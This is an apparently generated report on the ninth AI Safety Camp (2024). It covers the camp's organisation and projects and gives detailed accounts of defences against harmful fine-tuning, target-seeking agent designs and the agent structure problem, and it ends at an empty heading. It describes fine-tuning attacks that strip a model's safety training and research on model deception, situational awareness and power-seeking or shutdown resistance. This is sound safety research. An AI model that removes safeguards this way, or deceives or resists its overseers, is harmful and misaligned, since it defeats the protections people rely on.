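# AI Safety Camp 9 (2024): projects, results and assessment

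## How the ninth camp was organised, September 2023 to January 2024

AI Safety Camp is a part-time research program in which small teams spend about three months on a project meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Many of the team members are new to the field. The plan appeared on the web forum LessWrong in February 2018, and the first camp took place that year, judging by the dated posts on the forum's *AI Safety Camp* page. The earliest camps met in person, but the program had moved online by the fourth edition. It had run eight times before the 2024 edition, with 74 teams and 251 participants in total.

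The ninth edition (AISC9) ran online from January to April 2024. Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen organised it, both unpaid. Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics, had started the camp in 2018 and returned for the eighth edition. Ellen had co-organised seven of the eight earlier camps. By the end they counted 159 participants, nearly two thirds of the combined total for all earlier editions. Linsefors noted in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024) that this was the most participants the camp had ever had, with the smallest staff. Two organisers could manage that many people because they had handed much of their old work to the people proposing the projects.

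### From proposal to team

At the first five camps, the organisers accepted participants first and looked for projects afterwards. Everyone brainstormed ideas together, then joined a team based on the ideas they liked. Linsefors (2025), in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, recalls this as "kind of a mess" because it was hard to coordinate and some teams consisted of people who only superficially wanted the same thing. The organisers also spent more time on applications than on any other part of the camp, and often did not know how to judge whether an applicant suited a project that needed specialised skills.

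Since its eighth edition, the camp has started with the project. A *research lead* proposes one, chooses a team and works on the project with them. For AISC9, the process began on 13 September 2023 with a call for leads, Linsefors and Ellen's *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*. Applicants needed some research experience, such as a year of a doctorate, an earlier AI safety program or a research internship. Their idea did not have to be original, but they had to understand it and be able to explain why it mattered.

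Anyone who applied by 6 October got at least one call with the organisers and written comments on the proposal. The lead then had until 3 November to revise, and the organisers judged only the revised version. They looked at four things:

- the *theory of impact*, meaning the lead's account of how success would make the world safer;
- whether a remote team could carry out the plan in three months;
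- the downside risk, above all the risk of making AI more capable faster than it made AI safer, which was grounds for rejection;
- whether the lead had the skill, time and commitment not to let a team down.

AI Safety Camp's proposal template for a later edition gives an idea of what a proposal contains, since it offers four from AISC9 as models. Leads following the template describe the project's steps and a backup plan in case those steps fail, say what they will have produced by the end, and list ways the project could do harm.

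Accepted proposals were due to appear on the camp's website on 10 November, and anyone could apply to join a project until 1 December. In *AI Safety Camp 2024*, Linsefors (2023) told applicants to write for the lead of their favourite project, because the leads would read the applications themselves. The organisers would step in only if a project drew too many applications. Leads held interviews until 22 December, and every applicant was to have an answer by 28 December.

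The camp opened on the weekend of 13–14 January, and the research period ran from 15 January to 28 April. Each team had a coordinator, sometimes the lead, who scheduled meetings and checked on tasks. Members met weekly and promised at least five hours of work a week, or 75 hours each over fifteen weeks. That is about two weeks of full-time work, and some of it was spent getting to know one another. Linsefors and Ellen had only $99,000 left for stipends. They guessed that there would be about 60 participants and estimated that they could pay $1,000 to each team member and $1,500 to each lead who wanted it. They could not refund software subscriptions or cloud computing, which limited anyone planning to train large models.

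Linsefors concedes one of the format's drawbacks, which is that most participants no longer help invent the projects. A few leads have let their teams partly choose the project, against her explicit warnings. Research leads are also not mentors in the usual sense. Some teach, but the camp treats that as a bonus, and the lead is not always the most experienced person on the team. She defends the arrangement by arguing that people learn research by doing it, that experienced supervisors are scarce, and that a new field gains when juniors try out their own ideas. She expects the lessons and contacts people gain in three part-time months to matter more than the work they produce in that time.

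### Two streams, two views of the problem

The organisers disagreed about whether anyone can make advanced AI safe, so they divided the camp into two *streams*. Each organiser accepted projects into their own stream without needing the other's consent.

Ellen ran the stream called "To not build uncontrollable AI", for projects that would restrict companies from training and deploying ever larger models. He holds that there are fundamental limits to how far people can control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and that they therefore cannot keep it safe over the long term. If he is right, research on aligning AGI with human values cannot succeed, and the useful thing to do is stop companies from building it. Ellen also welcomed participants who thought only that safety research was behind schedule, or that companies were already doing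 growing harm with their existing models.

Linsefors ran the stream for "everything else", which included technical work on controlling AGI. She thinks alignment is probably possible, though she is not sure, and that researchers need more time to solve it. She was therefore glad to have projects that might slow AI down, provided they had no large side effects.

Her acceptance test was deliberately loose. A project needed a reasonable plan, a downside risk that was not too large, and a theory of change that worked under some reasonable and self-consistent set of assumptions, not necessarily her own. She discussed this with every lead in her stream. She reasoned that the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people explore best when they follow their own ideas. She answered the concern that weak projects would waste participants' time by saying that participants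 were adults who could read the plans and decide for themselves.

Ellen turned down about a third of the proposals he received and accepted 4, which implies roughly 6 proposals. Linsefors turned down about a fifth and accepted 25, which implies roughly 31. The organisers said that as volunteers they had settled for good enough, and that with funding they would have spent longer questioning leads and evaluating their plans. A place in Linsefors's larger stream is therefore decent evidence that the lead had thought about why the project might help, but weak evidence that anyone else expected it to work.

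### The 29 proposals

On 27 November, four days before applications closed, Nicky Pochinkov, who led one of the projects, posted short summaries of all 29 proposals on LessWrong. His *AISC 2024 - Project Summaries* (2023) sorts the proposals into six tracks by subject. The first track is Ellen's entire stream, and the other five make up Linsefors's.

| Track | Proposals | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting AI | 4 | Legal action, journalism, lobbying research and engineering rules aimed at how companies build and deploy large models |
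| Mechanistic interpretability | 6 | The study of the internal computations of a neural network in order to explain its behaviour |
| Evaluating and steering models | 6 | Evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, and ways of changing its behaviour |
| Agent foundations | 4 | Theoretical work on what agents, goals and optimization are |
| Other alignment methods | 6 | A mixed group of agent designs, training methods and literature reviews |
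| Other | 3 | Economic policy, controlled access to powerful models, and an online conference |

Researchers commonly *steer* a language model either by altering the activity inside the network while it is running or by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning comes up in several tracks because someone with bad intentions can also use it to remove a model's safety training.

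The tracks make the proposals easier to browse, but they overlap. For instance, some proposals in the evaluation track relied on interpretability methods, and some under "other alignment methods" were about steering.

### How many people took part

The 29 proposals drew 222 applications from would-be team members, about as many as the camp had received for 2022 (229) and 2023 (219). But AISC9 began with nearly twice as many projects as the eighth edition, which had run 14. Most of the growth must therefore have come from accepting a larger share of applicants.

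In late January, with the camp under way, the organisers reported 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five per team. In April Linsefors gave the total as 159, probably because she included research leads and the January figure did not. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), which the organisers had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, also gives 130 for AISC9, but as the number of participants who were not research leads. The difference of 29 is about the number of leads expected for 26 projects.

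This is an inference, and the match is less close than it appears. Only 26 projects were running in January, Paul Bricman had proposed two of the 29, and a few proposals had more than one lead. Latecomers could also explain part of the difference. The organisers published both totals without explaining why they differ.

*AI Safety Camp final presentations* (2024), the announcement of the final talks, reported that some projects had changed since the original plans and that a few had been cancelled. It is similarly unclear whether the cancelled projects were just the three proposals that had dropped out by January or included teams that gave up during the spring.

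### What records exist

Most of what is easy to find about AISC9 dates from before the work began. Pochinkov wrote his compilation to help applicants choose a project, and it gives each project's goal and the skills its lead wanted. He called the summaries lossy and said that most leads had not yet checked them. The summaries are good evidence of what 29 people hoped to do in November 2023, but they don't cover the work that followed.

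The final talks took place online on 27 and 28 April 2024. Each team had ten minutes, and the organisers recorded the sessions. The announcement lists the talks in five blocks of five or six, headed "Stop/Pause AI", "Mech-Interp", "Mech-Interp & Evals" and "Misc" (used twice). These blocks do not match the six tracks. The "Stop/Pause AI" block, for example, had at least five talks, although Ellen's stream had listed only four proposals. The abstracts were in a separate event description, and some were still unfinished when the announcement was published.

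In her closing post, Linsefors linked to a page with project summaries, outputs and recordings. AISC9 has no single written round-up on the forum, unlike the eighth and tenth editions. The tenth edition's round-up, *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), goes through that year's projects team by team.

The nearest equivalent is a running list of papers, posts and software that the camp keeps for all its editions. It has 22 entries for AISC9, covering 16 projects, with one paper listed twice. Five of the projects have only a note that something is forthcoming. The other eleven have something to read or run, though in one case it is a draft. The list depends on people sending in their work, and its latest dated AISC9 items are from May 2024, so projects missing from it may still have produced something. It also leaves out events, including the Virtual AI Safety Unconference, an online meeting whose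 participants supply the sessions. Organising the next one was among the 29 proposals, and it took place in May 2024. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* names the camp as a partner.

Gaps like these make it easy to credit the camp with too little, but it is just as easy to credit it with too much, because many leads were working on their subject before January 2024 and kept publishing about it for years. This report therefore uses two terms. A *credited output* is a post, paper, tool or event that its own text, or the camp's own list, attributes to an AISC9 project. *Related later work* is a publication by a lead or team member on the same subject that does not itself credit the camp. We cannot tell from the shared subject and author alone how much, if anything, related later work owes to the three months of the camp.

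Some results are still hard to credit to a single program. Linsefors gives the example of *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, which came from a project that started at AISC9 and continued at SPAR, another part-time research program. Both programs can fairly count the paper among their results.

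## Projects on understanding, testing and retraining neural networks

Fourteen of the 29 proposals were about how neural networks work, how to test them or how to change what they do. Twelve were in the interpretability and evaluation tracks. The other two, led by Marc Carauleanu and Domenic Rosati, proposed ways to train models. Many of the 14 projects involved reading or altering a model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input.

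The table gives each lead's question, based on the November 2023 summaries in *AISC 2024*, and any credited output. "Announced" means the team told the camp a write-up was coming.

| Research lead | Question | Credited output |
|---|---|---|
| Nicky Pochinkov | Can activations reveal the themes of the text a model is about to write? | Two papers, plus a third shared with SPAR |
| Alice Rigg | Can researchers explain capable models from their smallest parts upwards? | Eight separate pieces by team members |
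| Paul Colognese and Arun Jose | Can researchers detect an agent's objective from its activations? | Announced |
| Jamie Coombes | Can one software library cover the main interpretability methods? | The library obvs |
| Víctor Levoso | How do models apply facts from training in a new context? | Code for experiments |
| Michael Ivanitskiy | Do maze-solving networks search and represent goals internally? | None found |
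| Jacques Thibodeau | Do models stay aligned when they train themselves or their successors? | Announced |
| Rudolf Laine | How much do language models know about their own situation? | None found |
| Jett Janiak | What can very small language models do? | None found |
| Maxime Riché | How useful are existing alignment evaluations? | Announced; two posts on the subject in August 2024 |
| Henning Bartsch | Can training or steering make a model's written reasoning more faithful? | None found |
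| Rasmus Herlo | Can altered activations make a model behave more ethically? | None found |
| Marc Carauleanu | Does a model deceive less if it represents itself and others more alike? | None found |
| Domenic Rosati | Can a model accept changes towards human values but resist changes away from them? | Two papers and two posts |

Five of the fourteen projects have a credited output, three had only announced one, and six have neither. Rosati's team produced the most substantial results, though they differed slightly from what it had planned.

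### Looking inside the network

Most work on predicting language models' output focuses on the next token (a word or piece of a word). Pochinkov wanted to predict much further ahead. His team planned to convert generated texts into "chains of themes" and train a second model to predict each chain from the first model's activations. If this worked, researchers could tell roughly where a long answer was heading before the model had written it.

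The two papers credited to the camp alone deal with groundwork for this. One examines whether a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, has separable groups of neurons that specialise in particular tasks. The other is about *ablation*, in which researchers disable part of a network to see what it contributes. They must replace the missing activity with some value, and a poor choice can cause further damage. The third paper, *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, addresses the original question more directly.

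Rigg's project had the broadest aim of the six in the interpretability track. She argued that mechanistic interpretability helps with safety only if it "succeeds ambitiously", building up from small components to an account of how the most capable systems work. Her team was meant to improve the explanations themselves, automate more of the work and find better measures of a good explanation, but its members mostly worked on separate things. Michael Pearce reverse-engineered a network that recognises handwritten digits, and Leonard Bereska wrote a survey of the field. Others reimplemented published methods or studied Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. This work is useful, but it doesn't test whether explanation from the bottom up can reach the largest models.

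Several leads avoided that problem by choosing small models. Ivanitskiy's team planned to study toy transformers that solve mazes, because solving them reliably may require the network to search internally through possible routes. The concern is that training could produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Researchers can also easily vary the mazes to test the network on unfamiliar ones. The project had already run at the eighth camp, and its paper, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, is credited to that camp.

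Colognese and Jose approached the same concern with *probes*, simple classifiers that detect one piece of information in a network's activations. They planned to build a collection of toy agents and look for signs of each agent's goal. Levoso also chose toy tasks, to study how a model learns a fact in training and applies it elsewhere. Models do this inconsistently. For example, a model that has learned that A is B often cannot infer that B is A, a failure known as the "reversal curse". His team's code for the experiments is available, but the camp lists no write-up.

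Coombes had the more practical complaint that researchers kept writing their own one-off versions of the same tools. His team's library, obvs, was meant to save them that work. Its success depends on whether other people use it, and its appearance on the camp's list is not evidence that they do.

### Testing what models do

Janiak's TinyEvals project combined interpretability and evaluation. It used TinyStories, a set of very small language models that were trained on children's stories generated by ChatGPT and could write simple, coherent English. Janiak hoped that existing methods could explain most of what these models do. He planned to start by cataloguing their abilities and to publish the catalogue as a paper.

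Laine's project was about *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A model would need a good deal of it to deceive its developers successfully, or to copy itself and operate without them. Before the camp, Laine already had a dataset that tested whether a model understood how it could influence the world, and whether it could guess which stage of a model's life a piece of text came from, such as training or deployment. The camp team was to add categories and run experiments that could distinguish between competing explanations of a model's score. The camp reports no output from this extension.

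Thibodeau wanted benchmarks for a model that improves itself or trains its successor. He tentatively considered better training data a riskier route to improvement than better training algorithms, so the team would focus on how a model's behaviour drifts over repeated rounds of training.

Riché asked whether alignment evaluations measure what they are supposed to. Evaluators can ask a model about its preferences, have it play games, examine its internal states or see how it behaves under pressure, and these methods can give different results. His team was still working on drafts when the camp ended. Two long posts, *A Taxonomy Of AI System Evaluations* and *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, appeared on LessWrong on 19 August 2024 under the forum's AI Safety Camp tag. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. The posts are probably the finished drafts, though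 the tag is weaker evidence of this than an acknowledgement would be.

### Changing what models do

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but the written steps may not be what led it to the answer. Bartsch planned for his team to first measure how faithful the reasoning of various models was. They would then try to make it more faithful by fine-tuning a LLaMA model and by steering the model as it ran, and compare the results.

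Carauleanu proposed making deception harder by training models to represent themselves and others more similarly. Carauleanu calls this similarity *self-other overlap*. To deceive someone, a model has to represent that person as different from itself, for example as believing something the model does not. If an honest model and a deceptive one perform equally well in training, extra training that increases the overlap should therefore favour the honest one. The team planned to define the overlap precisely and test its effects in language models and in groups of agents that learn by trial and error.

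A useful assistant also has to distinguish itself from its user, so the plan called for more self-other overlap without much change in performance. The approach depends on whether training can achieve both. The project belonged to the company AE Studio. *Self-Other Overlap: A Neglected Approach to AI Alignment*, posted in July 2024, has the highest score of any post on the forum's AI Safety Camp page, but it is unclear what the camp team added to the company's own work.

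Herlo wanted to steer models by *activation addition*. His team would feed a model pairs of prompts with opposite ethical content and record how its activations differed. Adding that difference to the activations while the model was running should push it towards more ethical answers. The plan included tests of steering in both the ethical and the unethical direction, which is a sensible check on the method and also illustrates the problem Rosati set out to work on.

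### From asymmetric control to immunization

A method that makes a model more ethical can usually also be used to make it less ethical. In his project plan, *Asymmetric control in LLMs* (2023), Rosati pointed out that researchers had demonstrated steering by making models less moral or more power-seeking. The main benchmark for *model editing*, which changes specific facts a model has learned, measured success by how well an edit made the model say something false. Rosati called control that works in both directions *symmetric control*. He wanted to know whether *asymmetric control* was possible, where an intervention could move a model towards human values but not away from them.

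The plan expressed doubt about the project's chances: "Not convinced? Neither are we." The team would mostly work on measurement, by defining symmetry, building a benchmark and testing how symmetric existing methods were. Inventing an asymmetric method was the "moonshot" and might not happen. Rosati thought a negative result would still be useful as a reason for more caution in developing steering and editing.

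The team set steering and editing aside and worked on fine-tuning, and the moonshot became its main result. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, a June 2024 LessWrong post that credits the camp, explains the problem. Safety training seems to switch off a model's harmful abilities without removing them. Anyone with the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can switch those abilities back on by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. The developer cannot intervene after releasing the weights, so any defence must be built into the model before release.

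The paper of the same name, by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), appeared as a preprint in February, about six weeks into the research period, and in the *Findings* of the language-processing conference EMNLP in November. It proposes four conditions for calling a model *immunized*:

- **Resistance.** Harmful training never pushes the model past a harmfulness threshold chosen by the defender (strong resistance), or does so only after a large number of training steps (weak resistance).
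- **Stability.** The model performs about as well as before on harmless tasks.
- **Generalization.** The defence also works against harmful examples that the defender did not have, ideally including different kinds of harm.
- **Trainability.** Users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes at a similar cost. The authors treat this one as optional, since a model that nobody could retrain would also be safe from harmful retraining.

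Under weak resistance, a defence succeeds if the attack exceeds the attacker's computing budget. This assumes that the attacker cannot train a comparable model from scratch and, as the team acknowledged, that developers will stop releasing capable models with no safety training, which an attacker could use instead.

Only trainability remains from the original idea of asymmetry, because an immunized model should still learn harmless things while resisting harmful ones. Neither paper measures how symmetric steering and editing methods are, although this was meant to be most of the project. One team member, Łukasz Bartoszcze, published a post in February 2025 on the problems of representation engineering, a family of methods that includes steering.

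### Representation noising

The team proposed its defence in May 2024, a few weeks after the camp ended. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) starts by treating training as a path through the space of possible weights. The probability that fine-tuning reaches a harmful model within a given number of steps depends partly on how far the starting model's loss, its error on the harmful data, is above the harmful model's loss. It also depends on how easily training can get from one model to the other, which is determined by how steeply the loss changes along the available paths.

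The defender controls only the model's weights before harmful fine-tuning begins. According to the paper's theorem, this fine-tuning is least likely to succeed when the starting weights minimise the *mutual information* between harmful inputs and the activations they produce, which is how much one could learn about the input from the activations. If the activations contain little information about a harmful request, the later layers have little information to use, and fine-tuning has little to recover. The derivation relies on a simplified approximation, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that a trained model will resist harmful fine-tuning.

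In practice, the defender trains the model before release to reduce the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first term is the model's ordinary error on harmless text, and minimizing it keeps the model useful. The second measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it scrambles those activations. The third is the model's error on harmful text, with a minus sign because the defender wants that error to go up. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

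The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. The researchers attacked it by training it on harmful questions and answers from a dataset called BeaverTails. They ran six versions of the attack, which differed in the number of examples and the learning rate. A classifier then scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness.

| Defence | Before attack | After attack (range over six versions) |
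|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 |
| Additional safety training | 0.05 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Raising the error on harmful text only | 0.24 | 0.38–0.77 |
| The same, plus the harmless-text term | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 |
| Representation noising | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 |

More standard safety training did not help. Without the noise term, the defence failed under the stronger attacks. The strictest standard in the team's June post requires a defended model to be no more harmful after an attack than the original model was before any attack. Representation noising narrowly misses that standard here, scoring 0.08 against the original model's 0.05. It meets the standard in a second experiment on toxic text, where the original model scored 0.24 before the attack and the defended model scored at most 0.07 afterwards.

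The defence had little effect on the model's other abilities. Scores on seven standard benchmarks changed by no more than 0.02, and the model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the undefended version did. The model also resisted attacks that used five categories of harm left out of the defence training, with scores of 0.14 or less.

To find out why the defence worked, the researchers repeated it with some of the network's layers frozen, so that it could not alter them. Freezing the last third of the layers made almost no difference, but freezing the first ten removed the protection completely. This supports their view that other defences are shallow, changing mainly the layers closest to the output and leaving the harmful information intact in earlier layers. Probes were also worse at distinguishing harmful inputs from harmless ones in the defended model, and attacking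 the model did not restore the missing information.

The method's main weakness is generalization. The withheld categories still came from BeaverTails, so the attacker's examples closely resembled the defender's. Protection against harmful questions did not extend to toxic text, and even a different set of harmful questions could overcome this protection. Rosati and colleagues think real defenders are unlikely to have data so similar to an attacker's. They also found that stronger attacks could succeed and advise against treating the method as a comprehensive defence.

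The paper's acknowledgements do not mention the camp, but *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a May 2024 post, presents both papers as part of the team's work from AI Safety Camp and the research that continued from it. The acknowledgements thank several Canadian institutions for funding and computing, which the camp could not have supplied. Rosati was a doctoral student at Dalhousie University, so his team had resources that many others lacked.

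### How such defences have held up

In that May post, the team described its larger aims, which were provable guarantees of how hard it is to train a model towards a given kind of behaviour and a way for third parties to certify that a released model has such protection. Later work has made both look harder to achieve.

Early results showed signs of progress. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested safeguards against 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks in each of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Most of the attacks removed the earlier safeguards, but the paper's own method, TAR, withstood a wide range of them. The paper concluded that tamper resistance was a tractable problem.

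In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) retested TAR and four other defences, using models released by the defences' developers. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models, trying 40 configurations for each combination of attack and model. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. Every model, defended or not, ended up above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

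The study gives a reason to discount results like those of May 2024, although none of its five defended models used representation noising. Developers of defences have often reported that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps, even for the best defences. Defenders who choose the attacks themselves tend to find their defences strong, and the defenders chose the six versions in the table above.

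*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues, with formal proofs and experiments on small models, that removing harmful information from a model does not guarantee that it resists tampering. If the paper is right, a low level of harmful information in the activations cannot serve as the certificate that Rosati's team hoped for, even where the defence works.

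Other researchers have looked for different ways to immunize models. One approach reshapes the loss so that it curves very unevenly in different directions, which slows down ordinary training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that this is not enough by itself, because harmful training can still be fast where the loss is steep near the released weights. Its method is therefore also meant to place the model on a plateau. The derivation of representation noising had already included steepness as one factor in how easily training can reach a harmful model.

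Results also vary with the kind of model and attack. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), a defence called SpecDef stopped an image model from relearning Van Gogh's style for 50 passes over the training data, while two older methods failed within ten. This result covers one form of retraining and doesn't show that SpecDef would resist other attacks.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as an open question whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a real barrier to misuse. Few developers report testing this. The paper identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer has published results from pre-release tests of harmful fine-tuning.

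## Projects on agent theory, alignment proposals, policy and events

The other fifteen proposals had less in common. Some leads wanted to prove theorems about agents, while others planned a news website, a legal campaign or an online conference. The questions below again come from the November 2023 summaries in *AISC 2024*.

| Research lead | Question | Credited output |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Krawczuk | Can developers specify what a model may do, instead of what it may not? | Code |
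| Brian Penny | Can a news website build public pressure for safer and more ethical AI? | None found |
| Remmelt Ellen | Can copyright claims restrict the data that AI companies train on? | Draft paper |
| Tristan Williams | Do campaigns of messages to Congress work? | One report |
| Sahil | What happens inside minds, where acting is almost free and instant? | None found |
| Alex Altair | Does reliable success imply an agent-like internal structure? | One post |
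| Paul Bricman | Can software find agents in raw data? | None found |
| Johannes C. Mayer | Can people write down the algorithms of intelligence directly? | None found |
| Jobst Heitzig | Can an agent meet a target without maximising anything? | A series of posts |
| Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea | How promising is it to automate alignment research? | Three posts; a fourth on the subject in July 2024 |
| Eleanor "Nell" Watson | Can an AI system adapt to each user's values? | Announced |
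| Paul Bricman | How can a judge tell which AI debater is closer to the truth? | None found |
| Jonathan Claybrough | What could protect workers and incomes from the effects of AGI? | Announced |
| Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari | Can cryptography enforce rules on access to powerful models? | None found |
| Linda Linsefors | Can new organisers take over the Virtual AI Safety Unconference? | The event, in May 2024 |

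Seven projects have a credited output, two had only announced one, and six have neither an output nor an announcement. Some of those six may never have run, since *AI Safety Camp final presentations* does not name the cancelled projects.

### Agents that aim for a target

Heitzig's project, SatisfIA, is about agents that try to meet a target instead of maximizing something. His proposal describes an AI butler asked for 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C. It may take ten minutes and use $1 worth of resources, and it must succeed with at least 95 percent probability. The team calls such targets *aspirations*.

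*Aspiration-based designs: 1. Informal introduction* (2024) gives the reasons for avoiding maximisation. People have never agreed on what is valuable, and even if they did, they might be unable to write it down in a form a machine could use, or to check that the machine was following it. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective may take extreme actions to gain a little more of it.

The basic algorithm is in *Aspiration-based designs: 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024). The agent has to make the expected total of some quantity, meaning its average over chance, equal a given number. It starts with a model of the world that predicts the consequences of its actions. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each situation and with each action. It then repeats four steps:

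1. Give each action its own target. This is the current target if the action can still lead to it, and otherwise the nearest total that the action can lead to.
2. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower.
3. Choose between them at random, weighting the choice so that their targets average out to the current target.
4. Observe the result and set a new target. If the chosen action's target was a quarter of the way up that action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new situation's range.

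If the current target is $E$ and the two actions have targets $E_-$ and $E_+$, the probability of choosing the higher one is

$$p = \frac{E - E_-}{E_+ - E_-}$$

Suppose one step is left, the two actions are worth 4 and 10 on average, and the target is 6. The agent chooses the second action with probability (6 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 1/3, so its average result is ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 10 = 6.

Longer tasks also need the fourth step. In one of the team's examples, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can take public transport to a market and buy one or two packs of three, but it has only a 2/3 chance of arriving before the market closes. The trip yields between 2 and 4 apples on average, and the target is a quarter of the way up that range. If the agent arrives in time, it can buy 3 or 6 apples, so its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. If it arrives too late, it gets none. The overall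 average is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5, as intended.

The team proved that the algorithm always meets its target on average if the target is achievable and the world model is correct. That guarantee does not make an agent safe by itself, because an agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could meet the target on average by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm's first step makes such extremes less likely by keeping each action's target close to the current one. But if the current target is outside the range of the action the agent takes, it behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on.

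The stronger argument for safety is that targets leave room for choice. An agent usually has only one or very few ways to maximise something, but many ways to hit a moderate target, and even more if the target is a range. It can then choose a safe way, provided someone can tell it what safe means.

This proved difficult even in a toy problem. The agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could gather at most six a day. The team tried two simple rules meant to prevent extreme actions. Under one, the agent gathered the maximum on the first two days. Under the other, it did nothing for four days and had to gather the maximum on the last two. Both rules accounted for only one step ahead, so the team turned to measures that take later steps into account.

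One reader objected that the real problem is conflicting goals, since an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still fight people who would shut it down. The team agreed that targets are at most one part of safety, and replied that a system should reject tasks that interfere with other people's goals. That moves much of the problem to whatever decides which tasks to reject. The reader also cited arguments that agents with limited goals still tend to seek power. The team answered that these arguments seem to assume the agent picks at random among plans that meet its goal, whereas the team's agents would favour plans that gave them less power.

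The team also assumes a hard-coded decision algorithm, separate from the world model. This rules out agents that consist of a single trained neural network, so the method does not apply directly to today's language models. The team described the work as exploratory, without clear conclusions. About a dozen people from AISC9 and SPAR contributed a few hours a week. According to SatisfIA's website, a research group at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) hosted the project.

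### Does success imply an agent inside?

The SatisfIA project builds an agent from a world model and a decision algorithm. Altair asked whether anything that succeeds reliably must have parts like these. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, had posed the question in 2019, and John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it.

Altair led a team of six, which found the camp too short to produce a theorem. The day after the final talks, he posted *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), in which he instead tries to state the problem precisely. He uses *policy* for anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and reserves *agent* for a policy with three parts: a model of the world, a planning module that predicts the results of possible actions, and a representation of what it values.

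The formal version runs every policy in every environment of some large class. The environments must be varied, because a simple trick may be enough for similar ones. For instance, a policy that always follows the left-hand wall can solve any maze without loops. Altair then keeps only the policies that meet two conditions. After $t$ steps, their performance must be within $\delta$ of the ideal, and their description must be no longer than $n$. He writes $\text{struct}(\pi)$ for how agent-like a policy $\pi$ is inside, from 0 to 1. The aim is to find a function $\epsilon$ such that every remaining policy satisfies

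$$\text{struct}(\pi) \geq 1 - \epsilon(t, \delta, n)$$

and $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero as the policies run for longer and get closer to ideal performance. (The post has $\delta$ going to infinity in this limit, apparently by mistake, since $\delta$ is the distance from the ideal.) With such a function, someone who knew a model's size, running time and performance could calculate the least amount of agent structure it must contain.

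The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations. It could perform as well as any agent without modelling or planning anything. The limit on length is meant to exclude it. If each observation is a 0 or a 1, a table covering 30 steps needs over a billion rows, and the number doubles with each further step. A shorter policy with the same behaviour has to compress the table, and Altair asks whether the compressed version must look like an agent. The limit can't be too strict, or it would exclude agents as well. He also suggests adding environments until any given table fails because it lacks the right rows.

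None of this has been proved, and Altair says it is not even a conjecture yet because he has not defined performance or agent structure. Some policies might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure. A single short policy of this kind would refute the strongest version, because there are only finitely many descriptions below a given length. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. He also treats the policy as separate from its environment, which real agents are not.

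Other researchers have since made progress on one of the weaker theorems Altair listed, that successful policies end up containing a model of their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an approximate model of the environment can be recovered from agents that can reliably achieve many long-term goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions.

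*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) approaches the question through *regret*, the gap between an agent's performance and the best possible. If an agent's memory doesn't distinguish two situations that call for clearly different predictions, the agent keeps falling short on tasks that depend on the difference. An agent with low average regret must therefore keep track of the differences that matter for its tasks.

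These results fall short of Altair's goal. An agent's choices can contain enough information to reconstruct the world without the agent having a separate world model, since a large enough lookup table could contain the same information. The results also leave open whether the agent plans or represents its values. The papers are not outputs of the camp, although *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) cites Altair's post. Alfred Harwood, one of Altair's team members, published a related post in January 2025. It is listed on LessWrong's *Agent structure problem* page and generalises an older theorem that a good controller of a system must in some sense be a model of it.

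### Other theory and alignment proposals

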